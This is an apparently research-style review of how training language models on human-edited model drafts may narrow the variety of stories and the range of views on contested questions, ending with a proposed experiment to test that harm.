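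Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, measured roughly what the novelist would experience. They gave each model 1,100 prompts, including requests for riddles, stories and recommendations, sampled ten answers per prompt, and counted how many were functionally different. A story with the same plot but new character names counted as a repeat. A small model trained on 1,000 labeled pairs judged whether answers differed. It agreed with people on 79% of test pairs according to the main text, or 71% according to the appendix.

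Out of ten answers, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 different ones, Gemini 2.0 Pro gave 2.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. Small models repeated themselves less, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave 6.7. One prompt was to name a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains. Three of GPT-4o's five answers were Silver Mist or Silvermist, and the other two began with Luna. Eight of the researchers suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg.

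NoveltyBench also has a utility score, which gives credit only for new answers and weights them by quality. NoveltyBench assumes that after each answer the user has an 80% chance of asking for another. The 1-billion-parameter Llama scored only 2.8 out of 10, which means that much of its variety came from poor answers. But the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had the highest score, 4.6, ahead of GPT-4o's 3.3.

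Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured repetition across models as well as within them. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations, 58% of them for creative content. They took 50 answers to each of 100 requests from 25 models and compared the embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, so using several models would not add much variety.

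A similarity of 0.8 is less alarming than it sounds, because answers to the same request can be very similar even when they express different ideas. Jiang and colleagues report 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but those respond to different requests and share no topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Their median similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Ordinary pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. Neither study has a human baseline, so how this convergence compares with human writing is unknown. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a baseline but gave up when they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

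Newer models still repeat themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors on twelve topics. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, in line with the earlier result. Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected stories from 20 models in four languages. With an ordinary prompt, two characters drawn from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, as if the model chose from only about 14 equally common names.

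Infinity-Chat also gives a reason to expect preference training to add to the problem. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with reward models' scores. The scores matched the ratings less closely for answers that people rated about equally good. If a reward model scores one of two equally good stories higher, training will favor that story.

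### Place, character and plot

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to measure variety, because an embedding distance doesn't show what stories have in common. Models wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model described each story with one word for each of eight attributes: summary, main character, location, genre, narrative structure, cultural context, worldbuilding and imagery. The paper measures variety as the entropy of these labels, averaged over the eight attributes.

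Springer and colleagues compared base models with the finished assistants in two families, Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). The variety of the stories increased with model size among the base models but decreased with size among the assistants. They suggest that larger models fit the demonstrations more closely and so pick up more of their narrowness. In their own training runs, the models that best predicted held-out demonstrations wrote the least varied stories, and adding more demonstrations reduced variety further.

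The released assistants had also gone through preference training, so that comparison doesn't isolate SFT. The models that Springer and colleagues trained themselves do. They pretrained three small models and fine-tuned them on the SFT data from Tülu 3, with these average entropies:

| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
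| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| After SFT with the remedy | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |

If these figures are in bits, the drop of 1.68 in the largest model means the effective number of different labels fell by more than two thirds. The drop doesn't grow steadily with model size, though three small models are a weak test of that.

The remedy separates what a story is about from how the model writes it. Before pretraining, another model adds short tags, such as "location: Baghdad", to the documents, so the model learns to predict tags as well as text. During SFT, the model reads the demonstrations' tags but isn't trained to predict them. When someone requests a story, the model first produces tags, drawing on the range it learned in pretraining, and then writes a story that fits them.

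This recovered 73%, 56% and 85% of the lost entropy in the three models, and average accuracy on reasoning and knowledge tests stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary SFT. So most of the narrowing came from learning the demonstrations' choice of content, which the model doesn't need to write well. But the remedy is hard to add to an existing model, since variety stayed close to that of ordinary SFT when the tags weren't in pretraining.

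Springer and colleagues also varied the demonstrations. They took sets of about 200,000 stories from 2 million short stories by GPT-4o-mini, with each set covering 5, 14 or 48 topics, and trained the 2.5-billion-parameter model on each set. After ordinary SFT, the variety of topics in the model's own stories followed the variety in the training set. They found the same with sets limited to 8, 12 or 23 authorial personas. With the remedy, the training set's variety had much less effect, and hardly any for personas.

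This is good evidence that narrower demonstrations make a model's fiction narrower. It also counts against Fortier and colleagues' conclusion, from their metaphor experiment, that SFT data can amplify convergence but not introduce it. But cutting 48 topics to 5 is drastic, and editing drafts would presumably narrow a set of stories much less.

### If only good stories count

Much of a base model's variety consists of bad answers. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that only variety among acceptable answers has practical value, and that tuned models may then offer more of it than base models. For two stories with quality v₁ and v₂, each between 0 and 1, and similarity s, their score is

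v₁ × v₂ × (1 − s)

averaged over pairs of stories written for the same prompt. A pair scores highly only if both stories are good and they differ.

In a made-up example, a story is either good (1) or worthless (0), and two stories are either the same kind (s = 1) or completely different (s = 0). The base model writes ten kinds of story equally often, and 30% of its stories are good. The tuned model writes three kinds, and 90% of its stories are good.

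| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two stories are both good | 9% | 81% |
| Chance that they are of different kinds | 90% | 67% |
| Average score | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Different kinds of good story expected in 10 attempts | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Different kinds of good story expected in 100 attempts | 9.5 | 3.0 |

The tuned model scores more than six times as high, and a novelist who reads ten stories is slightly better off with it. The reply fails for someone who can generate a hundred stories and easily discard the bad ones. It also fails for readers as a group, who see thousands of stories of at most three kinds. Going back to the base model wouldn't help them much either, since most users would get a bad story.

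The reply is weakest in the comparison that matters for edited drafts, between a model tuned on edited stories and one tuned on stories written from scratch. If their stories are equally good, the quality terms are the same and the more varied model scores higher. The model tuned on edited drafts could still score higher if that training improved the quality of its stories more than it reduced their variety.

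Shypula and colleagues tested the argument on 100 creative writing prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge of both quality and similarity. These are the scores out of 100 for versions of Llama 3.1 70B that saw only the prompt, without examples:

| Version | Quality | Difference between stories | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.1 | 59.9 | 18.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 68.3 | 56.8 | 22.8 |
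| Tülu 3 after DPO | 90.2 | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| Tülu 3 after RL | 92.0 | 21.2 | 16.0 |
| Meta's own assistant | 69.4 | 29.1 | 11.3 |

SFT gave the best balance here because it raised quality and barely reduced variety. Preference training raised quality much further, but the loss of variety outweighed that gain. Across all four base models and three styles of prompt, the average combined score was 9.1 for the base models, 16.9 after SFT and 16.9 after DPO. The Tülu models therefore support the claim that tuning increases usable variety, but Meta's assistants don't, since both Llama 3.1 assistants scored below their base models with every style of prompt.

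The paper also reports that preference-tuned models beat SFT models at creative writing by a large and statistically significant margin. Its raw scores don't support this, because SFT and DPO each won six of their twelve comparisons.

Shypula et al. and Springer et al. both tested models trained on Tülu 3's SFT data, but only Springer et al. found that SFT made stories much less varied. The models differed in size, but the prompts may explain more of the difference in results. A writing prompt supplies a premise, whereas "Once upon a time" leaves everything open, so the model falls back on the character and setting it produces most often. If so, training on edited drafts would do the most harm to users who ask for a story without giving many details.

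### Asking for something different

If a user can get varied stories by asking for them, the model can still write them, and only its default behavior is narrow. In NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues found that asking worked for individual users. They requested eight answers to each of 100 prompts from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. When they kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, all three models roughly matched the variety of eight human writers. Rewording the prompt, or telling the model to strive for novel answers, helped only a little.

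Schaeffer and colleagues also had limited success with rewording the prompt. Among metaphors with a clear main idea, the most effective instructions, such as telling the model to be a poet known for startling imagery, reduced the share using the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this increase could be due to chance.

Another technique is to ask the model for several answers and a probability for each. Asking for probabilities may add little to a plain request for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o gave 100 answers to simple questions, its coverage was 87% with stated probabilities and 93% without them.

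Variety within one conversation doesn't guarantee variety across users, because everyone who asks for eight stories could get the same eight. Springer and colleagues had assistants write 2, 8 or 32 deliberately different stories per conversation, then pooled them across conversations. The pooled stories were more varied than those from ordinary prompts but clearly less varied than the base model's. So prompting restores most of the variety a novelist loses within a conversation, but less of the variety lost across users, even if every user asks for different stories.

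A company could do the asking for its users and keep track of what it has already given out. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested this with character names. The model writes a story with placeholders and proposes five sets of names, and a program picks a set whose names have been rare so far. This lowered the chance of a shared name from 7.3% to 0.4%. Banning the overused names made the models overuse other names, many of them invented. The method needs no retraining, but a story with only its names changed isn't new by NoveltyBench's definition, and plots would be harder to track than names.

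Models don't seem to stop repeating themselves on their own. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, talk among themselves for up to 1,000 rounds. The models' vocabulary kept growing, but their range of ideas stayed small, and none of 13 interventions, including new prompts and mixed groups of models, reliably widened it. Reddit discussions on matched topics covered a wider range. The models' conversations were aimless, though, and a novelist who rejects an idea and asks for another influences a model much more strongly.

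### Edited stories as training data

Two findings support the worry that training on edited drafts makes a model's fiction less varied. Li and colleagues found that stories people revised from a model's draft were less varied than stories only people had worked on. Springer and colleagues found that a model trained on a less varied set of stories writes less varied stories. Springer and colleagues trained only on unedited model-written stories, so it is an inference that edited drafts lose enough variety to have this effect.

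A model can pick up a habit from its training data. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced the stories about Elias and the lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Editors who see one draft at a time won't notice such a habit, so a company would have to count names, settings and plots across its demonstrations and tell editors which ones to change.

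It could also have annotators choose the place, the characters and the conflict before they see a draft. Most of the narrowing in the tagging experiment came from the choice of content, so this should preserve much of the useful variety even if a model then helps with the prose, although this is also an inference. The benefit might also be lost in later training, since the two finished Olmo 3 models wrote equally few different stories even though they had trained on different demonstrations.

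## Contested questions and plural values

Suppose thousands of people ask an assistant whether the government should spend more on education. There is no single correct answer, but we can ask how well the assistant's answers represent public opinion. The assistant could give different users different answers, or give everyone the same answer covering several views. Training on less varied drafts could directly reduce the variety between answers, but its effect on the range of views within each answer depends on what the drafts contain.

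### Two kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) names these possibilities. Under distributional pluralism, a model's repeated answers to a question match the spread of views in a chosen population. Under Overton pluralism, the model sets out all the reasonable views and may do so in a single answer. (The Overton window is the range of positions the public finds acceptable.) The paper also describes steerable pluralism, in which a model adopts a particular perspective on request.

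A Pew Research Center survey asked Americans what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education. Of the respondents, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% called it a lower priority and 3.9% said the government shouldn't do it. Three imaginary models could answer 1,000 users like this:

| What the 1,000 users read | Distributional pluralism | Overton pluralism |
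|---|---|---|
| About 540, 340, 80 and 40 answers, each arguing for one of the four positions | Yes | No |
| 1,000 similar answers, each explaining all four positions | No | Yes |
| 1,000 similar answers, each arguing for a top priority | No | No |

The second and third models are equally narrow by most measures of diversity, but only the third never shows its users three of the four positions. The finished Olmo 3 models lost about 78% of the base model's diversity on PRISM's prompts, which could mean they became more like either the second model or the third.

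### How editing could remove a view

Suppose annotators' views are split as they were in the survey, and each annotator edits a draft that calls education spending a top priority. If half of those who disagree leave that position alone, 77% of the edited answers will call it a top priority, although only 54% of the annotators think so. Anyone who reads the dataset later will see broader agreement than the annotators had.

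An annotator is even less likely to change how a draft frames the question. If the draft discusses only whether to spend new money on teachers or buildings, an annotator who would prefer a tax cut can correct every figure and still approve a text that never mentions one.

The closest experiment to this is in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with three political propositions, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph about each proposition. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of the edits were minor. They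 preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases.

Readers who didn't know how the paragraphs were produced rated the AI-assisted ones as more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more confident, by 7.8 points. The AI-assisted paragraphs were also more alike on most of the 29 attributes they rated. The writers had said they didn't want AI to make their views look more extreme, but warning a second group that it tends to do so didn't lead them to edit more often.

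These drafts started from each writer's own opinion, so they probably needed less correction than a company's drafts would. An annotator who disagrees with a draft's whole position may well change it more than 23% of the time. The experiment is better evidence about emphasis. People approved paragraphs that expressed their views more strongly than they had themselves, even though they could compare them with the versions they had just written.

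This seems to conflict with the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which heavy users of a model wrote more neutral essays. The results may differ because Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position, whereas people in the other trial could ask for an essay without stating one. If so, a company's drafts would tend to be neutral when the prompt reveals no opinion and too emphatic when it does.

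Having people write first doesn't fully protect their views if a model then rewords the text. Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, using an expert's feedback. The students' own revisions had changed the essays in different directions, but the models' revisions moved them toward support for the cars. One student had written that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The paper gives examples like this but doesn't count them, so we can't tell how often the models changed a conclusion.

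False agreement can also make the drafting model look better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with people's labels using the average F1 score, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1. The score was 0.47 for people who had worked alone and 0.79 for people who had been shown those same GPT-4 labels as suggestions. A company that used its edited answers to check how well its drafts represent the annotators' views would likewise overestimate the match.

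### Whether drafts change people's minds

Reading a draft could also change annotators' opinions, so that they really do agree with it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from a version of GPT-3 instructed to argue for one side.

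People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it was good, and an assistant that opposed social media had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterward, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shifts in opinion were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction. Few people noticed the bias, and even when the assistant argued against their view, only 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

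The effect on what people wrote was strongest among those who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was also clear among those who took four to six minutes. Annotators who work quickly may therefore be more susceptible to the effect, though people who cared less about the subject may also have written faster.

*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News reports that people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who didn't. This included those who accepted none of the suggestions. An earlier version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that warnings before or after the task didn't prevent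 the shift.

So even an annotator who rejects a draft and rewrites it may already have moved toward its position. But the researchers in both studies deliberately made the assistants one-sided and measured opinions soon after a single task. Ordinary drafts on contested questions are often more balanced, which should weaken the effect, but an annotator may read hundreds of them. As with doubtful facts, people can avoid some of the influence by forming a view before they see a draft. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts.

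### When one answer contains several views

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that much of the diversity a model loses in training reappears inside its individual answers. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, the latter of which had gone through SFT and RL from human feedback. They sampled five answers to each of 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4 labeled each answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

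Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the chat model's answers presented both. The chat model's five answers to the same question were also more consistent, with about twice as much word overlap between pairs as the base model's. Its answers were more than ten times as long, which left much more room for a second view. On this evidence, training made the model less pluralistic in the distributional sense but more pluralistic in the Overton sense.

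To check whether the chat model's answers had lost useful content, Lake and colleagues used 50 open-ended questions from LIMA. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base model answer was and how much of its content the chat model's answer covered. The base answers that the chat model covered least tended to be unhelpful.

This is good evidence that a fall in diversity can overstate the loss of views. But it comes from a small, old model, and "both" is a crude label. An answer can mention a view only to dismiss it, and many political questions have more than two sides. Some of the questions also had a factual answer. One was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and presenting both sides of that question is not an improvement. Lake and colleagues also point out that their method can't detect views that never appeared in the base model's answers.

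A balanced tone doesn't guarantee that an answer covers a wide range of viewpoints. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality. An editor looking for bias may approve a cautious, centrist answer that leaves out most of what people on either side believe.

When a model's drafts all give the same answer to a contested question, editors can leave that answer alone without removing any view, as long as it explains the main positions fairly. But if every draft omits the same position, the trained model will probably omit it for everyone.

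### Training a model to match public opinion

A company that wants distributional pluralism can train for it directly. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) took 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, including the one on education spending, and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 70% of them. The loss was cross-entropy, as in ordinary SFT, but the target for each question was the full distribution of the public's answers instead of a single person's answer.

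Jo measured the mismatch between the model's answers and the public's with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability would have to move between options and how far. On questions that weren't in the model's training data, the average distance fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 after. Setting a single temperature for all questions reduced it only to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires knowing the public's answers. Temperature also can't change the order of the options. If a model predicts that most people call education spending a lower priority, a higher temperature lowers the probability of that answer but never puts "top priority" first.

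Training on one subject usually improved the match on others. For example, training on questions about politics improved the match on questions about trust in institutions. So a company might not need to survey people on every issue. But training on the opinion questions lowered the model's accuracy on most subjects in a general knowledge test. In a separate experiment, after Jo trained the model to match short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it often cut its stories short and told jokes without punchlines.

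The most important limitation for an assistant is that the new distribution didn't seem to carry over to prose. Jo asked the model trained on the surveys about the death penalty, universal healthcare and other topics, and found no discernible difference from the original model's responses. Learning which letter to choose on a survey evidently didn't teach the model to write from different points of view.

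### What annotators can choose from

Preference training could in principle restore the range of views that SFT has narrowed, but annotators can only choose among the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, the annotators' choices can't show that some of them wanted one that drew on their faith.

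The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each prompt, people chose among four answers: one balanced, one at each end of a scale of values, and one that a Llama model gave by default. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, and another from survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their average scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that contained only 41% of people's scores.

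Sampling more answers didn't help much. Only 15% of sets of four answers from the same model contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that favored survival values. Raising the temperature didn't reliably increase these shares. But when the researchers asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% and 53%, so the models could give such answers but rarely did by default.

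Zhang and colleagues then tried to train two Llama models toward each end of the two scales. Fine-tuning on ordinary sampled answers barely worked, even when the answers came from 21 models. When the answers were written to differ, the trained models beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same model judged both the training answers and the results, so these rates may be somewhat too high. The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators.

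Unlike these annotators, an editor who wants a religious reply can write one. But that means replacing most of the draft, and editors often keep a draft's main points even when they change most of its words. Showing editors several drafts with different values would make it easier for them to choose another position. Using models from several companies probably wouldn't provide enough variety on its own, because the 21 models mostly shared the same values.

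### Whether everyone should get the same answer

There is a good case for giving everyone one balanced answer on political questions. Each user learns what other people think, and the company doesn't use its reach to promote one side. The opinion-shift experiments strengthen this case, because an assistant that consistently favors one position could shift many people's opinions toward it. The survey by Zhang and colleagues supports the case less than it seems to. People's average scores clustered around "balanced", but someone who chose a traditional answer half the time and a secular one half the time would also get a balanced average.

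Critics object that a balanced answer hides a choice of values, because somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, how much space each one gets and what the question is. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of Overton pluralism, whose results depend on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible. In the education example, giving all four positions equal space would make a view held by 3.9% of people look as common as one held by 53.8%. The survey also had no option for cutting the education budget, so people who wanted a cut had to choose the same answer as people who were happy with current spending.

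Distributional pluralism doesn't avoid this choice, because someone still has to pick the population and the options. It also leaves the answer each user gets to chance. If an assistant reproduced the survey's proportions, about 4 users in 100 would read that the government shouldn't increase education spending, without knowing that most other users had read the opposite. The company could truthfully say that its answers matched public opinion, even though no user had seen more than one view. Random variation is more useful to someone who sees many answers together, such as a researcher who uses a model to simulate a survey.

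For an assistant that talks to one person at a time, the Overton standard therefore seems the better default for policy questions, as long as users can ask for a particular perspective and the company explains how it chose which views to present. It is less suitable for personal matters, such as when a grieving person wants religious comfort and doesn't need a survey of attitudes to death.

Under this standard, similarity among edited answers is a minor concern. Omissions that all the drafts share are more serious, because editors easily miss them. A company could ask people with different politics what a fair answer must include before they see any drafts, then give that list to the editors.

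### Why a measure of spread isn't enough

Most of the statistics in the studies of narrowing measure how much answers differ, not which views they express. The survey's four shares have an entropy of 1.03, which gives an effective number of 2.8 views. If a model reversed the order, 53.8% of its answers would oppose increasing government spending on education and only 3.9% would call it a top priority. Its entropy would be the same, although about three quarters of its answers would have to change to match the public's.

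A fall in entropy is just as ambiguous, because it can happen whether or not the model has lost a position. If a model drops the least popular position and keeps the others in proportion, the effective number of positions falls from 2.8 to about 2.5. It falls by the same amount if the model keeps all four positions but gives the most popular one 65% of the time instead of 54%.

Embedding distance can't identify a lost view. Rios-Sialer argues that diversity is meaningful only in context, so the people affected should say which differences matter to them. On a question like education spending, this means listing the positions first, then checking the answers for each one.

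Some newer tests check which opinions an answer expresses. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, which extracts opinions from public discussions, groups similar ones, and uses a model to judge which of these groups an answer expresses. Unlike an entropy score, the result identifies the missing opinions, so an editor could add them. But the model may overlook views it rarely encounters, which is why *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends checking such models' judgments against people's, especially on unfamiliar perspectives.

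## How the harm could be tested

No published study seems to have trained matched models on edited drafts and on answers written from scratch, then measured both the quality and the variety of their answers. A company could collect the data for such a test with a few hundred hours of annotation, but the test would need more training runs than most studies use. The experiment proposed here would use four sets of demonstrations to separate the effect of narrower content from the effect of a more familiar style.

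### What existing studies leave untested

*Fine-tuning with HED-IT* (Occhipinti, Marchi and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing this harm. Two annotators edited Italian dialogues from film scripts and from ChatGPT, and the researchers fine-tuned three sizes of the open base model Pythia on either the originals or the edited versions. Raters found the output of the models trained on edited dialogues slightly less machine-like at every size, by 0.10 to 0.15 on a five-point scale. But the researchers didn't train a model on dialogues written from scratch, so the study can't show how edited drafts compare with human writing. Each model also wrote only one dialogue per prompt, so we can't tell how much its answers to the same prompt would vary.

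In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3.1 on answers to the same prompts from people, from one model or from four models. They then measured the perplexity of the trained models' output under the original Llama, where lower perplexity means more predictable text. For the smaller model, the average was 2.68 after training on human answers, 1.38 after four models' answers and 1.26 after one model's. This fits the idea that narrower data make a narrower model, but the study included no edited answers. The human answers were also about a third as long as the model-written ones, and perplexity rises with clumsy prose as well as with varied prose.

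In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small assistants on math problems from a published curriculum and on teachers' comments on essays. This made the output more varied mainly on the surface, and didn't widen the range of things students were asked to do. Both assistants had already gone through a developer's full training, which may have limited what they could still learn, so a fair test should start from a base model.

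A machine's suggestions don't always narrow people's work. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) compares people, a machine, and people correcting the machine on the task of labeling the situations that words in a sentence describe. The suggestions increased the number and diversity of the annotations, but the study didn't train any models on them.

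### Four sets of demonstrations

The team would choose about 2,000 prompts covering factual questions, advice, reasoning, stories and contested issues. It would recruit one pool of annotators and randomly assign half to write responses and half to edit model drafts. Nobody should do both, because people who have read drafts may remember the phrasing or adopt the opinions. The groups should be the same size, since a set written by 40 people will probably be more varied than one written by 10.

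| | People's own style | Model's familiar style |
|---|---|---|
| Varied content | Written from scratch | Written from scratch, then reworded by the model |
| Narrow content | Written from scratch, then selected for narrow content | Edited model drafts |

Several people would answer each prompt without seeing a draft. The team would pick one answer per prompt at random for the from-scratch set. A model would reword those answers for the reworded set, and the original writers would check that it had kept their points. The editors would correct drafts from the same model.

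The selected set is the hardest to build. The team would label the content of every answer, such as the advice it gives or where its story takes place, and then choose one human answer per prompt so that the content varied as little as in the edited set. In the example of the quarrelling friends, 85% of the edited answers recommended talking it over. If 60% of writers would give that advice to any one friend, two answers per prompt are almost enough, because at least one would recommend it for 84% of prompts. If only 25% would, the team needs seven answers per prompt.

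Choosing the from-scratch set at random from the same pool matters, because any selection might change more than the content. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), which fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, shows the value of this control. The researchers kept the quarter of their examples with the best-structured reasoning and predicted that training on it would beat training on a random quarter by more than 2 points, but the selected quarter led to a score of 69.5 and the random quarter to 69.0.

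Suppose the trained models' stories get these variety scores, from 0 to 1: 0.60 for the from-scratch set, 0.58 for the reworded set, 0.51 for the selected set and 0.50 for the edited set. Narrow content lowers the score by 0.09 in people's own style and by 0.08 in the model's style, an average of 0.085. The model's style lowers it by 0.02 when the content is broad and by 0.01 when it is narrow, an average of 0.015. The two averages add up to the 0.10 difference between the from-scratch and edited sets. With results like these, the company should change how annotators choose content and could let a model handle the wording.

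This arithmetic only works if the sets match as the table assumes, so the team should check that the reworded and edited answers have similar perplexity under the base model. Schaffelder and Gatt's results suggest how large the gap could be. The smaller Llama's median perplexity was 1.3 on its own answers, 2.6 on other models' and 7.0 on people's.

If the budget allows, annotators could produce a fifth set by editing human drafts under the same instructions. This would measure how much of the narrowing comes from editing itself, as the story experiment by Li and colleagues suggests some of it may. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), translators similarly edited human translations as well as machine ones.

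### Length, quality and cost

Edited answers tend to be longer, which could affect both how good and how varied a model's output looks. The gap depends on the task. In the collection by Artemova and colleagues, it almost disappears when the task is to rewrite a given text:

| Task | Written from scratch, average tokens | Edited draft, average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 27 | 61 |
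| Summaries | 74 | 98 |
| General questions | 89 | 128 |
| Stories and other open-ended writing | 226 | 278 |
| Rewriting | 241 | 243 |

The simplest way to make the written and edited answers comparable is to give writers and editors the same target length for each prompt. Raters who don't know how each answer was produced should then score its quality. If the two sets still differ in length or quality, researchers can drop answers until the sets match, or adjust for the difference in the analysis.

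If drafts help people write better answers, however, matching on quality removes that benefit from the comparison and makes editing look worse than it is. The team should therefore compare the answers both as people wrote them, so that a company can see which method produces the better assistant, and at equal quality, so that researchers can see whether narrowing is harmful in itself.

Comparing equal numbers of answers also puts editing at a disadvantage, because editing is faster. One annotator in Occhipinti and colleagues' study wrote 17 dialogues an hour from scratch but edited 39. At those rates, a company with a fixed budget could train on more than twice as many edited answers as answers written from scratch, so the team should also compare the two methods at equal cost.

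At those speeds, writing three answers from scratch and editing one draft for each of 2,000 prompts would take about 400 hours, and would cost about $8,000 at the $20 an hour that Artemova and colleagues paid their editors. The speeds come from one person writing short dialogues, and medical answers or long stories would take much longer.

### From fine-tuning to the finished assistant

The team would fine-tune copies of one base model on each set, then put every copy through the same preference training and RL. It should measure all outcomes after each stage. Differences after SFT can disappear after later training, as they did in Olmo 3, so a test that ended at SFT could lead a company to the wrong choice.

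In preference training, each model should write its own candidate answers, and one fixed reward model should score them all. A narrow model produces fewer kinds of answer to score, which is one way the harm could spread, and the experiment would miss it if every model learned from the same ready-made comparisons. Measuring entropy and pass@k before RL would show whether any model's answers had too little variety left for exploration.

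Each repetition should start from the base model with a new random seed, which changes the order of the data and other random parts of training. Repeating only the RL stage from one fine-tuned model takes less compute but understates how much results vary by chance. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports some RL-only repetitions and notes that they don't measure variation in the full process.

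The test also has to account for sampling temperature, because raising it could make a narrower model's stories as varied as another model's, perhaps with worse prose. Springer and colleagues therefore plotted variety against judged quality at several temperatures. If one model's stories are more varied at every level of quality, its advantage doesn't depend on the temperature.

### What would count as harm

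Variety should be the main outcome only where users need it. The team should choose one primary outcome for each type of task before training begins, along with the smallest loss that would matter. These are suggestions:

| Task | Primary outcome | Smallest loss that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Accuracy on one attempt | 2 percentage points |
| Crisis and medical messages | Share of replies with the standard advice and every exception the person's case requires | 2 percentage points |
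| Doubtful questions | Log loss, which penalizes misplaced confidence | A rise of 0.05 |
| Math and programming | pass@16 | 3 percentage points |
| Stories | Share of pairs of acceptable stories, from separate conversations, that differ in place, character or plot | 0.05 |
| Policy questions | Share of the main positions that an answer explains fairly | 0.05 |

The main comparison is between the finished models trained on the edited and from-scratch sets. Suppose the edited-set model's stories score 0.06 lower, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.10 lower. This would count as harm because the interval excludes zero and includes losses larger than 0.05. An interval from 0.03 lower to 0.02 higher would count as no meaningful harm because it rules out a loss of 0.05. If the whole interval were above zero, editing would have helped. An interval from 0.08 lower to 0.04 higher would be inconclusive,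 and the team should report it as inconclusive, not as "no difference".

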